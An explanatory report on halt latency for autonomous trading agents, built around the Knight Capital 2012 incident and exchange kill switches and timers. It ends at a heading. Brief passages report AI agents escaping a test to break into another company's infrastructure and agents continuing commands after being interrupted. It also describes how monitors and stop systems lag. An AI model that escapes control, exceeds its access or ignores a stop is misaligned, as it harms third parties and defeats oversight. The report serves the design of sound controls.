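# Halt latency of autonomous trading agents: measuring the time from a stop command to the last action

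## What halt latency is and where the time goes

Halt latency is the time between a command to stop an automated trading or payment agent and the moment the agent's last action takes effect. Suppose a trading agent sends an order to buy shares every second, and at 10:00:00 a fault makes it start buying the wrong company's shares. A supervisor presses pause at 10:05:00. Orders keep going out for another 35 seconds because the command takes that long to reach the software that can block them. A few orders already sent are still waiting at the exchange, and the last of these is filled at 10:05:50, so the halt latency is 50 seconds.

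An agent here is software that decides on and carries out trades or payments without a person approving each one. It repeats a loop in which it observes (reads prices, its own holdings, perhaps the news), decides what to do, and acts by sending an order or a payment. A conventional trading algorithm decides by fixed rules or a statistical formula, and a pass through the loop can take less than a thousandth of a second. A language-model agent uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to decide, and a pass usually takes seconds. If the agent checks for a stop command only when it observes, and the command arrives a moment later, the agent finishes the pass and sends one more order before it stops. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026), which put a language model in command of drones, concluded from the delays observed that emergency stops belong in separate,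 deterministic mechanisms beneath the model.

### The trading terms

An order is an instruction to buy or sell a stated amount, often with a limit on the price. An exchange matches buyers' orders with sellers', and each match is a fill. If a fill covers only part of an order, the exchange can keep the rest as a resting order, which stays open until someone trades against it, the sender cancels it or it expires. A firm's fills add up to its position, which is the shares or contracts it owns or owes.

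Trading software usually splits a large trade into small orders and sends them over the day. Traders call the full instruction ("buy 100,000 shares by the close") the parent order and the small orders child orders. Stopping the parent order prevents new child orders but does not cancel those an exchange has already accepted.

Many firms reach an exchange through a broker, which takes legal responsibility for the trading it lets through. Orders leave through an order gateway, a program that checks them and passes them on. The gateway is an enforcement point, a component that can refuse an action whatever the agent does. An order can pass through several enforcement points. For example, the guidance on exchange risk controls from FIA, the futures industry's trade association, places checks at the trader, the broker and the exchange.

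An enforcement point can block only the orders that pass through it. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), a rule from the US securities regulator, dealt with customers who sent orders directly to an exchange under their broker's identifier, bypassing the broker's systems. Without a filter in between, the broker could be unaware of the trading and have no way to control it, and a kill switch in the broker's gateway would not have stopped those orders.

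An enforcement point can stop an agent without any information about it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how about 700 OpenAI agents escaped a test in July 2026 and broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

### Six time points and the stages between them

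Six moments are enough to describe a halt. The clock times belong to the example above, with an alert and a confirmation added.

| Point | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| t0 | The agent takes its first harmful action | 10:00:00 |
| t1 | The first alert goes off | 10:02:00 |
| t2 | A person or an automatic rule gives the halt command | 10:05:00 |
| t3 | Enforcement points refuse all new actions | 10:05:35 |
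| t4 | The last action already released takes effect | 10:05:50 |
| t5 | The operator has evidence that everything has stopped | 10:09:00 |

Detection runs from t0 to t1. Its length depends heavily on whether a control checks actions before they are sent or a monitor reviews them afterwards. OpenAI's monitor for customers' agents reviews actions afterwards, and OpenAI's developer guide, *Misalignment monitoring*, warns that an action may already have completed before the monitor identifies a concern. Stopping the request does not undo the action.

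Escalation, from t1 to t2, is mostly the time people take to read the alert, decide that it is real and find a colleague who is authorized to stop the agent. *AI Kill Switches*, a briefing for policymakers by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), lists what that colleague needs to know, including where the incident originates, which intervention would halt it with the least disruption, and who owns that mechanism and how to reach them. An automatic rule can cut this stage to almost nothing, but it will cause some false stops.

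In many incidents, t2 never occurs. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 he kept. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for economic harms and mostly technical for agentic systems. A trading agent belongs to both groups, so we can't tell from these findings which gap matters more for it.

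Propagation, which runs from t2 to t3, is easy to underestimate because a pause button looks instantaneous. *The Kill Switch With a Latency Budget Your Incident Never Met*, Pan's essay for software engineers, follows a typical command through each system. The operator changes a setting on a dashboard, which takes about 0.2 seconds. The setting then takes 1 to 3 seconds to reach regional copies of a database. A delivery network in front of the database may serve the old value for another 30 to 60 seconds, and each server running the agent checks for the current value only once a minute. A web client that checks on its own schedule can add up to another minute. At the upper end of each range, the total is just over three minutes.

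These are typical settings rather than measurements of one system, but at least one real system appears to have the same mechanism. OpenAI built a system called Control Room to stop workloads on its research infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, it halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, attributes the delay to a cache of recent answers in the step that authorises each request to a model. Until the cache refreshes, that step can still permit requests from a job that someone has ordered to stop.

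Pan gives an organisational reason why firms seldom know their own halt latency. One team builds the agent, another runs the settings service and a third handles deployment. Each makes changes that are sensible for its own part of the system but add a few seconds, and nobody is responsible for the total.

Drain is the stage from t3 to t4, when the block is in place but actions released earlier can still have consequences. Some of these actions are in flight, meaning they have left the agent but nobody has yet accepted, rejected or completed them. Others are resting orders, and how long they take to fill depends on other traders. The drain is zero if nothing is outstanding at t3, but if the firm leaves a resting order in place, it can last until the order expires.

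Confirmation comes last, at t5, and until then the operator cannot tell a slow halt from a failed one. Perez warns that a stop at one point may leave activity running elsewhere, which applies to any firm that trades through several brokers or exchanges. For such a firm, t3 is when the last route closes, so a dashboard that turns red when the first route closes shows t3 too early.

### Halt latency, full stopping time and the figure vendors quote

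Halt latency is t4 minus t2, or 50 seconds in the example. Full stopping time is t4 minus t0, from the first harmful action to the last effect, or 350 seconds. Halt latency measures how quickly a firm's systems carry out a decision to stop. Full stopping time also includes the time taken to notice the problem and make that decision, so a firm with excellent systems can still trade in error for an hour.

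Published figures often cover less than halt latency or full stopping time. OW-KAI Technologies' *Agent Kill-Switch* (2026), the documentation for a commercial control product, promises to block all of an agent's actions in under 500 milliseconds. That figure is t3 minus t2, so it omits the drain, which is part of halt latency. It also omits detection and escalation, which full stopping time includes. OpenAI's 35-second figure has the same limits. A trading agent under such a system could lose access to its model within 35 seconds while its earlier orders continued to fill.

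The drone researchers report that their server's checks add a median of 0.12 milliseconds to a call. They state that this bounds the time to refuse a command, not the time to stop a vehicle. An aircraft is still moving after it accepts its last command, much as an accepted order is still open.

Sources differ on when the clock starts. OpenAI counts its 35 seconds from the decision to intervene, whereas 凤凰网 counts them from when Control Room receives the instruction. These moments may be nearly the same when a monitor sends the command automatically, but not when a person first has to log in and find the right job. Here, t2 means the moment the person or rule gives the command.

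### Four things that people call stopping

"Stop the agent" can mean blocking its new orders, cancelling its resting orders, closing its positions or ending its process. Any of these operations can succeed while the others fail.

The narrowest kind of stop command only blocks new orders. The US broker Alpaca offers customers a setting named "suspend_trade", and Alpaca's *Account Configurations* describes its effect only as blocking new orders, which does not cover orders already resting at an exchange. Kill switches differ in whether they also cancel resting orders. FIA's *Order Handling Risk Management Recommendations for Executing Brokers* (2012) defines a kill switch as a control that disables trading and cancels all resting orders. Cboe's *Kill Switch Control* describes a switch on the market operator's futures exchange that rejects new orders but cancels open ones only as an option.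 An operator could therefore truthfully report having pressed the kill switch while its resting orders were still being filled.

If a stop command cancels orders without blocking new ones, the exchange removes every resting order, but a second later the agent detects that they are gone and sends replacements. A cancellation can also fail because another trader's order reaches the exchange first and fills the resting order.

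Closing a position means trading out of it, for example by selling shares the agent bought in error. It is the only one of the four that deals with trades that have already gone through, and it requires more orders. At Alpaca it is a separate request from cancelling, and according to Alpaca's *Cancel All Orders & Position Liquidations Through API*, that request submits new orders to liquidate the holding. A block on the whole account may therefore stop the orders that would close the position. Without a block, the agent may buy the shares back. Since t4 marks the agent's last action, the operator's closing trades fall outside halt latency, though they can take longer and cost more than the halt.

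Finally, ending the process stops the agent from making new decisions, unless other software restarts it. But its resting orders remain on the exchange's computers, and a broker's software may hold a parent order and keep sending child orders from it. Some exchanges offer cancel-on-disconnect, which withdraws a firm's resting orders when its connection drops. FIA's *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024) has a section on it. A firm that has not enabled it cannot count on ending the process to clear its orders. It is less dangerous for the agent to keep running while its orders are blocked. It can keep sending orders without trading a share, provided that an enforcement point refuses each one and the agent has no other route to the market.

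### How much trades before everything stops

The time points make it possible to estimate exposure, the value that the agent trades or pays in error before everything stops:

X = r × (t3 − t0) + Q

Here r is the value traded in error per second until the block takes hold, and Q is the value of actions released before the block that complete after it. The rate r counts fills and not orders sent, so an order still waiting at t3 enters the sum once, through Q. In the example, suppose that fills run at $5,000 a second and that $60,000 of waiting orders fill during the drain:

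X = $5,000 × 335 + $60,000  
X = $1,735,000

About $1.5 million of this had already traded when the supervisor pressed pause. Halving the propagation time would have prevented $87,500 of trades, and pressing pause a minute earlier would have prevented $300,000.

The formula assumes a constant rate. Real agents speed up, slow down and run out of counterparties, so for them the first term becomes the sum of the actual rate over each second from t0 to t3. Exposure also differs from loss, because shares bought in error can be sold, and the loss depends on the sale price.

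The SEC used the same arithmetic to justify its 2010 rule. A malfunctioning algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, enters $6 million of orders every second. If nobody notices for two minutes, it enters 120,000 orders worth $720 million. This figure is an upper limit on the value traded, because not every order is filled, and it covers only the time before someone notices. At the same rate, a control that then takes half a second to block orders adds as much as $3 million, and one that takes 35 seconds adds as much as $210 million.

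Pan multiplies a similar rate by the time from the decision to stop until the agent actually stops, and calls the result the incident's minimum cost. It is a minimum because it leaves out everything before t2, which was most of the exposure in the worked example above.

The cases below come mostly from conventional trading algorithms, because few people have published timings of halted AI agents. Existing tests often measure something other than time. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) counts how many more commands language-model agents ran after researchers interrupted them during a routine server check, but this doesn't show how many seconds they took to stop.

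## Knight Capital, 2012, and forty-five minutes without a halt procedure

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, sent erroneous orders to the stock market for about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. The main record of that morning is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order that Knight consented to without admitting or denying the findings. The faulty software was a conventional trading algorithm, and Knight's staff had to work out how to stop it while it was trading.

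### An old function on one server

Knight's order router, SMARS, received parent orders from the firm's other systems and split them into child orders for the exchanges. It ran on eight servers, which still held a function named Power Peg that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had relied on a counter that added up the shares traded for each parent order and stopped the code when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter earlier in the router's program and did not retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg could no longer stop when an order was complete, but this did no harm as long as nothing activated it.

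In July 2012 Knight prepared for a New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) programme for small investors' orders, due to open on 1 August. Its programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the old function's flag, a yes-or-no setting that determined which function the router ran. Setting the flag to "yes" would start the new function on servers that had the new code, but would still start Power Peg on any server that didn't.

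Technicians installed the new code in stages from 27 July, and one of them missed the eighth server. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

When flagged orders arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending child orders regardless of how many had already filled. Another part of Knight's systems recorded that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this on to SMARS, the router. SMARS obtained over 4 million fills from 212 parent orders, in 154 stocks and for more than 397 million shares.

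### Placing the morning on the time points

| Point | What happened at Knight | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Before t0 | An internal system sends the first of 97 error e-mails | about 8:01 |
| t0 | The market opens and the erroneous trading begins | 9:30 |
| t1 | Senior staff see large positions building up | at the open |
| t2 | Halt command | no record |
| t3 | Block on new orders | no record |
| t4 | The erroneous trading ends | about 10:15 |
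| t5 | Confirmation | no record |

The same fault produced the e-mails when some customers sent orders for trading before the open. The e-mails referred to SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". All 97 went to a group of Knight staff before 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. If they had, they would have been warned almost an hour and a half before the first harmful trade.

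Even without the e-mails, senior staff noticed the positions at the open. The positions were collecting in an account that held fills the firm's systems could not match to an open parent order. The account also held positions from other sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

Knight's main risk monitor, PMON, tracked positions after trades had taken place. It sent no automatic alerts, so someone had to watch the screen. That person also had to know the limits for each account, because PMON didn't show them. PMON also lagged when volumes were high, which made its reports inaccurate that morning.

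The NYSE's chief executive said the exchange contacted Knight "within minutes" of the open, according to Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, in *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown*. Press accounts differ slightly on the timing. According to Arab News' *Knight Capital gets $400 million rescue* (2012), the exchange took about ten minutes to trace the orders to Knight, and Knight took another ten to find the source. A newspaper report excerpted in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012) puts the first call at about 9:35 and adds that the NYSE called several times "before deciding to shut the firm off".

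That last phrase is the closest the published accounts come to describing a halt command. It comes from unnamed sources and gives no time. The SEC's findings don't mention such a command and state only that Knight eventually stopped sending orders. Without t2 and t3, nobody outside the firm can calculate Knight's halt latency, which could have been two seconds or twenty minutes. Only the full stopping time is available, and it was about 45 minutes.

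Even the end of that interval is approximate. The exchange later cancelled some of the morning's trades, using a window from 9:30 to 10:15, according to The TRADE. But Silver-Greenberg and colleagues report that total NYSE volume peaked at 9:58, fell sharply and was near its recent average at 10:15, so most of the erroneous trading may have ended some minutes before then.

### The repair that spread the fault

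Knight's technology staff tried to fix the router while it was still connected to the market. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. Customers' orders still carried the reused flag, and without the new code those seven servers ran Power Peg when they received it, so the fault spread from one server to all eight.

Rolling back the new code was a reasonable thing to try. The software engineer John Allspaw points out in *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (Kitchen Soap, 2013) that engineers commonly respond to trouble after an update by restoring the last version that worked. Knight's staff had installed new code that week and had reason to suspect it. Allspaw also warns against treating the SEC's order as an explanation of the accident, since its purpose was to establish which rules Knight had broken. The order does not cover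 what the staff saw on their screens, why a rollback looked right to them, or who was directing the response.

The SEC did not give a time for the repair either. The Arab News account implies that Knight located the source of the orders at about 9:50. A rollback soon afterwards would fit the peak in volume at 9:58, but this is a guess. The repair raised the rate r in the exposure formula. It probably also delayed the halt, because the problem grew after the staff had removed what looked like its cause.

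If Knight had disconnected SMARS before rolling back the code, the mistaken rollback would not have led to any orders reaching the market.

### What the average rates hide

Over 45 minutes, or 2,700 seconds, the totals give these averages:

4,000,000 fills ÷ 2,700 s ≈ 1,480 fills per second  
$460,000,000 ÷ 2,700 s ≈ $170,000 of eventual loss per second

The second figure implies an average loss of about $10 million a minute, but multiplying that rate by the length of a delay can misstate the delay's cost, partly because the trading was uneven. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues found that NYSE volume was 12 percent above its recent average in the first minute, 116 percent above it in the third and six times the average at the peak. These figures cover all firms' trading, but they suggest that Knight lost much less per minute early on than it did later.

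The larger problem with the loss per second is that the final loss depended on the prices at which Knight could get out of its positions after the orders stopped. A better or worse sale would have changed the loss per second without changing the stopping time. Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks that it had not meant to buy. In 74 others it had sold about $3.15 billion more than it owned and would have to buy the shares back. Knight asked Goldman Sachs that same day to take over the positions (Goff, 2012, *Knight rescued after $400M cash infusion from clients*), and Goldman agreed to buy the shares at a discount. The loss came to about 7 percent of the combined $6.65 billion.

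Knight could not undo much of the trading. The NYSE cancelled trades at prices 30 percent or more from the opening price, which applied to only six of about 140 securities under review, according to Bloomberg News' *Knight Trading Loss Linked to Dormant Software*. The firm first put its loss at $440 million. In its quarterly results, Knight Capital Group (2012) reported $461.1 million, made up of $457.6 million in trading losses and $3.5 million in professional fees. The loss exceeded the $365 million in cash Knight had held at the end of June, and the firm survived because investors put in $400 million and took most of the company.

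The $6.65 billion in positions is the better measure of exposure. It is a minimum for the value traded, because shares that Knight bought and sold again during the 45 minutes left no position. Averaged over those 2,700 seconds, it comes to about $2.5 million a second.

### The Market Access Rule

The SEC brought its case under Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, which it adopted in 2010 and which began to apply in July 2011. The rule covers brokers with direct access to an exchange, whether they trade for customers or for themselves. They must have controls reasonably designed to prevent orders that would take a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital threshold, and to prevent erroneous orders, including those outside set price or size limits and those that look like duplicates. Brokers must describe these controls in writing and review them regularly, and their chief executives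 must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

The controls must prevent orders from entering the market, so they have to sit where they can block an order. PMON could not block anything. Knight checked orders at several places before they reached its router, SMARS, but had no adequate check on the orders SMARS sent out. As an example of a missing control, the SEC cited a comparison of the orders leaving the router with those entering it, which on 1 August would have shown millions of child orders from 212 parent orders. The account that collected the positions had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop an order. Elsewhere in the firm, one trading group had strategies that shut down automatically when their losses passed a limit.

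Knight also had no procedure for halting SMARS when the router misbehaved, and no supervisory procedures for responding to an incident. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on "when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market", but it did not set a time limit for doing so. Knight's fault under Rule 15c3-5 was the lack of a procedure, and a firm that had one but carried it out slowly would be a different case. The law firm WilmerHale, in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, told clients to study the order because the SEC had issued no formal guidance on the rule. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty in its first enforcement action under the rule.

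Allspaw objects that phrases such as "reasonably designed" lead people to judge controls by their outcome, since the same controls would have seemed reasonable the day before the accident. He also doubts that a document can prescribe how to diagnose a fault under pressure. Both points are fair, but they are weaker objections to guidance on disconnection. A rule such as "disconnect the router if its fills exceed its parent orders" doesn't require anyone to foresee a missed server or a reused flag, or to diagnose the fault.

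### Would a kill button have saved Knight?

Many traders at the time thought Knight should have stopped trading sooner. One former high-speed trader told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that he would have been surprised if it had taken even a minute or two, and others described a simple command that stops all trading at once.

A stop button shortens propagation, and also the drain if it cancels resting orders, but it doesn't shorten the time people take to decide to press it. If disconnecting SMARS would have taken three minutes, about as long as the slowest settings in Pan's example, an instant button would have removed only those three minutes from the 45. The available evidence suggests that most of the time went on escalation. Staff knew from the market open that something was wrong, and they spent the time looking for the cause, checking eight sets of software before they found it, according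 to Bloomberg News.

The claim is more convincing if the button would have changed the decision itself. Staff who could not tell which system was at fault could still have stopped the whole firm, but that would have cut off a tenth of US share trading, including customers' orders, based on a lagging monitor. Time spent weighing those consequences counts as escalation time. *Knight Capital CEO expects new rules to avoid trading glitches* (Los Angeles Times, 2012) reports that Knight's chief executive, Tom Joyce, said afterwards that a problem in one trading area should not shut down an entire firm, and that there were things to consider "before you just hit the big red button".

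Allspaw (2019) calls deliberately halting trading a sacrifice decision, in which people accept a sure loss now to avoid a possibly larger one. He contrasts Knight with the NYSE, which chose to halt its own trading for about three hours in July 2015 after a technical failure. Critics called that halt unnecessary. An employee who expects blame for stopping too early has a reason to wait for more evidence.

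After the accident, much of the industry proposed an automatic limit, which avoids the wait for someone to decide to stop. The Industry Working Group (2012), made up of exchanges, brokers and investment firms, suggested that each exchange add up the absolute values of a broker's net positions in all stocks. The exchange would warn the broker as the total approached a set limit and shut down the broker's trading session if the total exceeded it. An authorised person at the broker would have to confirm before trading resumed. The group wrote that preliminary data showed the limit "would have helped" in recent events.

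Measured this way across all venues, Knight's positions reached about $6.65 billion. They grew by an average of $2.5 million a second, so a $500 million limit would have stopped trading after roughly 200 seconds. The stop would have come somewhat later because the positions grew slowly at first, and also if each exchange had counted only its own share of them. Even a stop after ten minutes would have cut the 45-minute stopping time by more than three-quarters.

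The limit is hard to set because a broker of Knight's size builds up large positions on an ordinary busy day, and a limit low enough to catch a fault in its first seconds would also stop legitimate trading. At a public SEC roundtable that October, all the panellists in one session supported kill switches but disagreed on how to build them, according to SIFMA's *SEC Roundtable on Market Technology*. They also wanted time to talk to the firm before a switch was triggered, which would restore some of the escalation time that an automatic limit removes.

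## Exchange kill switches and what they leave running

CME Group, which runs several US futures exchanges, has published enough detail about its kill switch for readers to trace a halt message by message. Firms send CME orders for futures contracts, which are agreements to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now.

### Who can press CME's switch

Every firm that trades on CME needs a clearing firm to guarantee its trades, which means paying if the trading firm cannot. According to CME Group's *Enforcing Kill Switch*, the clearing firm's risk administrators have access to the kill switch automatically and can give access to the company that sends the orders, which CME calls the execution firm. CME's own staff can also use the switch.

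An administrator can stop a whole clearing firm with all its customers, one execution firm, or one Sender Comp, which identifies one firm's use of one connection. Each kill instruction covers one target, so stopping three of a firm's Sender Comps separately takes three instructions, and the block is incomplete until the last one takes effect. A single kill on the execution firm would stop all three, along with anything else the firm was trading.

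A clearing firm's kill switch works only on the exchanges where that firm guarantees the trades. Suppose a trading firm uses one clearing firm for CME's main exchange and another for the Chicago Board of Trade, which belongs to the same group. If the first clearing firm uses its kill switch, the trading firm's Board of Trade orders stay active.

A kill at CME stays in force until an administrator removes it at the level where it was applied, and an execution firm cannot lift one that its clearing firm applied. At Cboe's futures exchange, only the trade desk can reset a kill switch, but the kill also ends when the exchange restarts its system for the next trading segment. If the agent is still running then, its orders can reach the market again without anyone having decided to let it resume trading.

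### What the switch blocks and cancels

Once a kill is in force, CME rejects most of the firm's messages. CME Group's *Message Impact* lists what still gets through.

| Message from the firm | CME's response during a kill |
|---|---|
| New order, or a change to an existing one | Rejects it |
| Cancel one order | Rejects it |
| Ask for the status of an order | Rejects it |
| New mass quote | Rejects it |
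| Cancel all orders or quotes in one contract or group of contracts | Rejects it |
| Cancel all orders in a market segment | Accepts it |
| Cancel all quotes | Accepts it |
| Heartbeats and other messages that maintain the connection | Accepts them |

CME lets the two broadest cancel messages through because each can cover several exchanges, and the kill may apply to only some of them.

While CME is canceling the firm's resting orders, a trader who sees one dangerous order still open can't cancel it alone, because ordinary cancels are blocked. The trader has to cancel everything in that market segment or wait for CME to cancel the order. The trader also can't query CME's order system for the order's status.

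CME Group's *Kill Switch* states that the switch cancels all day orders, which expire at the end of the trading day, and all good-till orders, which can stay open for longer. It has these exceptions:

- CME does not cancel mass quotes. A mass quote is a single message that posts buying and selling prices for many contracts, and market makers (firms that continuously offer both to buy and to sell) use them for options. During a kill the firm can withdraw all its quotes, but it can't replace a wrong price with a right one.
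- CME does not cancel resting orders in a closed market. If someone kills an agent on a Friday evening, its good-till orders can still be there when trading resumes.
- CME does not cancel resting orders in the last 30 seconds before a market opens. A kill 20 seconds before the open would block new orders, but those already waiting could still trade at the opening price.

CME has a separate protection for mass quotes. FX News Group's *CME Group to introduce new MQP Session Linking functionality* described an extension planned for the second quarter of 2026. If the protection were triggered on one connection, it would cancel the firm's quotes on all the connections the firm had linked.

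The firm receives a rejection for each blocked order, with text such as "Kill Switch enforced by Clearing Firm Admin for Executing Firm". For each resting order that CME cancels, the firm gets a report with a code showing that a risk-management tool cancelled it. The version of CME Group's *Kill Switch* for programmers also states that firms should confirm the status of their orders with CME's support desk, and that CME offers the service only on a "best-efforts basis".

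### How far one second goes

CME gives a time only for blocking, which it says takes less than a second, "though the cascading cancellations may extend beyond this time frame".

| Point | What happens at CME | Time from the command |
|---|---|---|
| t2 | An administrator sends the kill | 0 |
| t3 | CME rejects the target's new orders | Under 1 second |
| t4 | The last resting order fills, if any fill after the block | No figure |
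| t5 | The firm has a report for every order, or CME's support desk confirms their status | No figure |

Since mass quotes survive the kill, a market maker's t4 may not come until the firm withdraws them itself.

A second of propagation is short compared with the delays in the Knight case. At Knight's average rate, one extra second would have added less than a thousandth to its unwanted positions. With an exchange switch this fast, propagation is a small part of the full stopping time if someone presses the switch promptly and it covers every route the agent uses.

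### When a fill arrives before the cancel

A cancellation is a message that has to reach the exchange's matching engine, the program that pairs buyers with sellers. The engine processes messages for a given contract one at a time. If another trader's order gets there before the cancellation, the resting order fills.

In this example, an agent has a resting order to sell 50 contracts. The times are illustrative.

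| Milliseconds after the command | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | An administrator sends the kill (t2) |
| 300 | The exchange starts rejecting the agent's new orders (t3) |
| 310 | The exchange issues a cancel for the resting order |
| 312 | Another trader's order to buy 50 contracts reaches the engine and fills against it (t4) |
| 313 | The cancel reaches the engine and finds nothing to remove |
| 320 | The firm receives a report of the fill |

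The halt latency is 312 milliseconds, including 12 for the drain. If the other trader had wanted only 20 contracts, those would have traded and the cancel would have removed the remaining 30. If the cancel had arrived two milliseconds sooner, none would have traded.

According to CME Group's *Cancel on Disconnect*, when CME tries to cancel an order that has already filled completely, its system rejects the request with the reason "Too Late to Cancel". A faulty agent's orders are especially likely to fill before they can be cancelled, because an order at a mistaken price is a bargain for the first trader to reach it. With thousands of resting orders, the last in the cancellation queue stay exposed the longest.

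### One halt latency for each connection

An exchange's switch has no effect on the agent's orders elsewhere. A firm that trades through several exchanges and brokers therefore has a separate halt latency for each connection, and the halt is over only when the slowest one finishes:

L = max(L₁, L₂, …, Lₙ)

A firm's halt latency is the longest halt latency among its connections, all counted from the same command. Suppose one exchange clears the agent's orders in 2 seconds, a broker takes 40 seconds to answer the phone and cancel another set, and a third venue removes the rest when a 60-second timer runs out. The firm's halt latency is 60 seconds, and a faster kill switch at the first exchange would not change it.

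The slowest connection may add less exposure than a faster one. If an agent trades $50,000 a second at one venue and $1,000 a second at another, two extra seconds at the first add $100,000, while an extra minute at the second adds $60,000. A firm deciding which connection to speed up first needs to know each one's trading rate as well as its latency.

Pressing the switches one after another adds delay. If each takes 20 seconds to find and press, the third command leaves 40 seconds after the first. A single control inside the firm that sends all the commands at once avoids this delay. UK rules (*Means to ensure resilience*, Article 12) require firms to be able to cancel orders at every venue immediately.

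### Stopping at the firm or at the exchange

A switch inside the firm can be the most precise, because the firm knows which of its programs sent each order. FIA's 2024 guide recommends that firms build switches that can target individual trading systems, and suggests that both the trader and the person responsible for risk be able to operate them.

Software sold to trading firms can split the work of halting trading across several screens. On the Trading Technologies platform, a risk administrator disables trading for a company, user or account in the setup application. Traders cancel resting orders in an order-book window and stop a running algorithm in another window. Taking one of these steps may not accomplish the other two.

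A firm-side switch also depends on the firm's own systems. It can't block orders that bypass it, such as those Knight's router generated after the firm's checks, and it can't cancel orders if the firm has lost its network.

An exchange's switch still works in these cases. In a comment letter reported by Markets Media, the trading firm Citadel argued that exchanges are best placed to watch many firms consistently, but that their switches do not replace each firm's own controls. However, an exchange can identify only what is visible through the connection, and several customers of one broker may share a connection. FIA (2013) told the CFTC, the US futures regulator, that a kill should then affect only the customer at fault, and that the broker should stop that customer if the exchange cannot separate them.

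A firm's own kill switch is better for stopping one faulty agent among many, while the exchange's is better when the firm no longer trusts its own systems or cannot reach them. A firm that relies on only one of them is poorly protected against some failures.

### Cancelling when the agent goes silent

Both kinds of switch need a command from a person or a rule, but cancel-on-disconnect does not. The firm's software and the exchange send each other short heartbeat messages when they have nothing else to send, and if the exchange receives nothing for long enough, it cancels the firm's resting orders.

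The heartbeat interval sets how long the exchange waits before ending a silent session. CME Group's *Session Layer* recommends an interval of 5 to 60 seconds and says the exchange ends the session after two intervals without a message, so the wait is 10 to 120 seconds. Cboe's *Automatic Cancel on Disconnect or Malfunction* also allows two silent intervals on its futures exchange and sets a minimum interval of 5 seconds, so the shortest wait is 10 seconds.

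Crypto exchanges offer a timed "cancel all" function that works even if the connection stays up. The agent asks the exchange to cancel all its orders after a set time, and keeps renewing the request before the time runs out. Kraken runs the countdown in its trading engine and recommends 60 seconds, renewed every 15 to 30 seconds. The example in BitMEX's *Cancel All Of Your Order(s) After a Specified Timeout* uses 60 seconds, renewed every 15. The example in Binance's *Auto-Cancel All Open Orders (TRADE)*, for futures, uses 120 seconds, renewed every 30, and the agent has to set a separate countdown for each contract it trades. The minimum countdown is 5 seconds in both Binance's *Set Auto-Cancel All Open Orders (Kill-Switch) Config (TRADE)*, for options, and Polymarket's *Set Auto-Cancel*, for a prediction market.

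If an agent renews a timeout of T seconds every h seconds, its orders stay open for between T − h and T seconds after it fails. On Kraken, with a 60-second timeout renewed every 30 seconds, orders stay open for about 30 seconds if the agent fails just before a renewal and the full 60 if it fails just after one.

| Service | Timer | Longest wait before cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| CME Group | Two intervals of 5–60 s | 10–120 s |
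| Cboe futures | Two intervals of at least 5 s | 10 s at the minimum setting |
| Kraken | 60 s, renewed every 15–30 s | 60 s |
| BitMEX | 60 s, renewed every 15 s | 60 s |
| Binance futures | 120 s, renewed every 30 s | 120 s |
| Binance options | At least 5 s | 5 s at the minimum setting |
| Polymarket | At least 5 s | 5 s at the minimum setting |

A shorter timer cancels orders sooner, but it also cancels good orders whenever the network falters for a few seconds. Binance checks its futures countdowns about every 10 milliseconds but advises against setting them too short.

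These timers detect silence, so they don't stop an agent that is still connected and sending bad orders. At CME, any message from the firm shows that the connection is alive, so a runaway agent's own orders keep the timer from expiring. CME also limits messages per second and logs out a connection that goes far enough over the limit, which triggers cancel-on-disconnect, but an agent trading the wrong contract at a normal pace would stay under that limit. A timer can also miss a frozen agent if a separate program sends the heartbeats, because that program can keep renewing the timer after the part of the agent that makes decisions has frozen.

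An operator can also stop an agent by cutting its connection. This stops new orders at once, but the exchange's cancel-on-disconnect function leaves resting orders open until a timer runs out. With CME's longest recommended interval, those orders may keep filling for two minutes after the disconnection. A normal logout can leave them open even longer, because CME does not cancel any orders after one. Even when the connection is cut, the function leaves orders that are good until cancelled or until a set date, which CME's kill switch would cancel. It also fails if a market is in a period when nobody can cancel orders.

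CME sometimes cuts a connection that is disrupting its systems. According to CME Group's *About the Global Command Center (GCC)*, the session's resting orders then stay active unless the firm has enabled cancel-on-disconnect. Without it, the firm has to cancel those orders using the kill switch, a separate order-management tool or the phone.

FIA's 2024 guide notes that when a firm trading through a broker loses its connection to the broker, the broker's systems typically don't pass a cancellation on to the exchange. The exchange is still connected to the broker, so its own timer never starts, and the firm has to contact the broker to have the orders cancelled.

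Exchanges also differ in what happens after the timer fires. Kraken's countdown switches itself off, and Polymarket's does not cover orders placed later, so an agent that recovers can resume trading without protection. Binance's options version rejects new orders until a heartbeat returns, but a recovered agent may send one without human approval. None of these timers can therefore replace a kill switch that stays on until a person lifts it.

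### The cost of stopping halfway through a hedge

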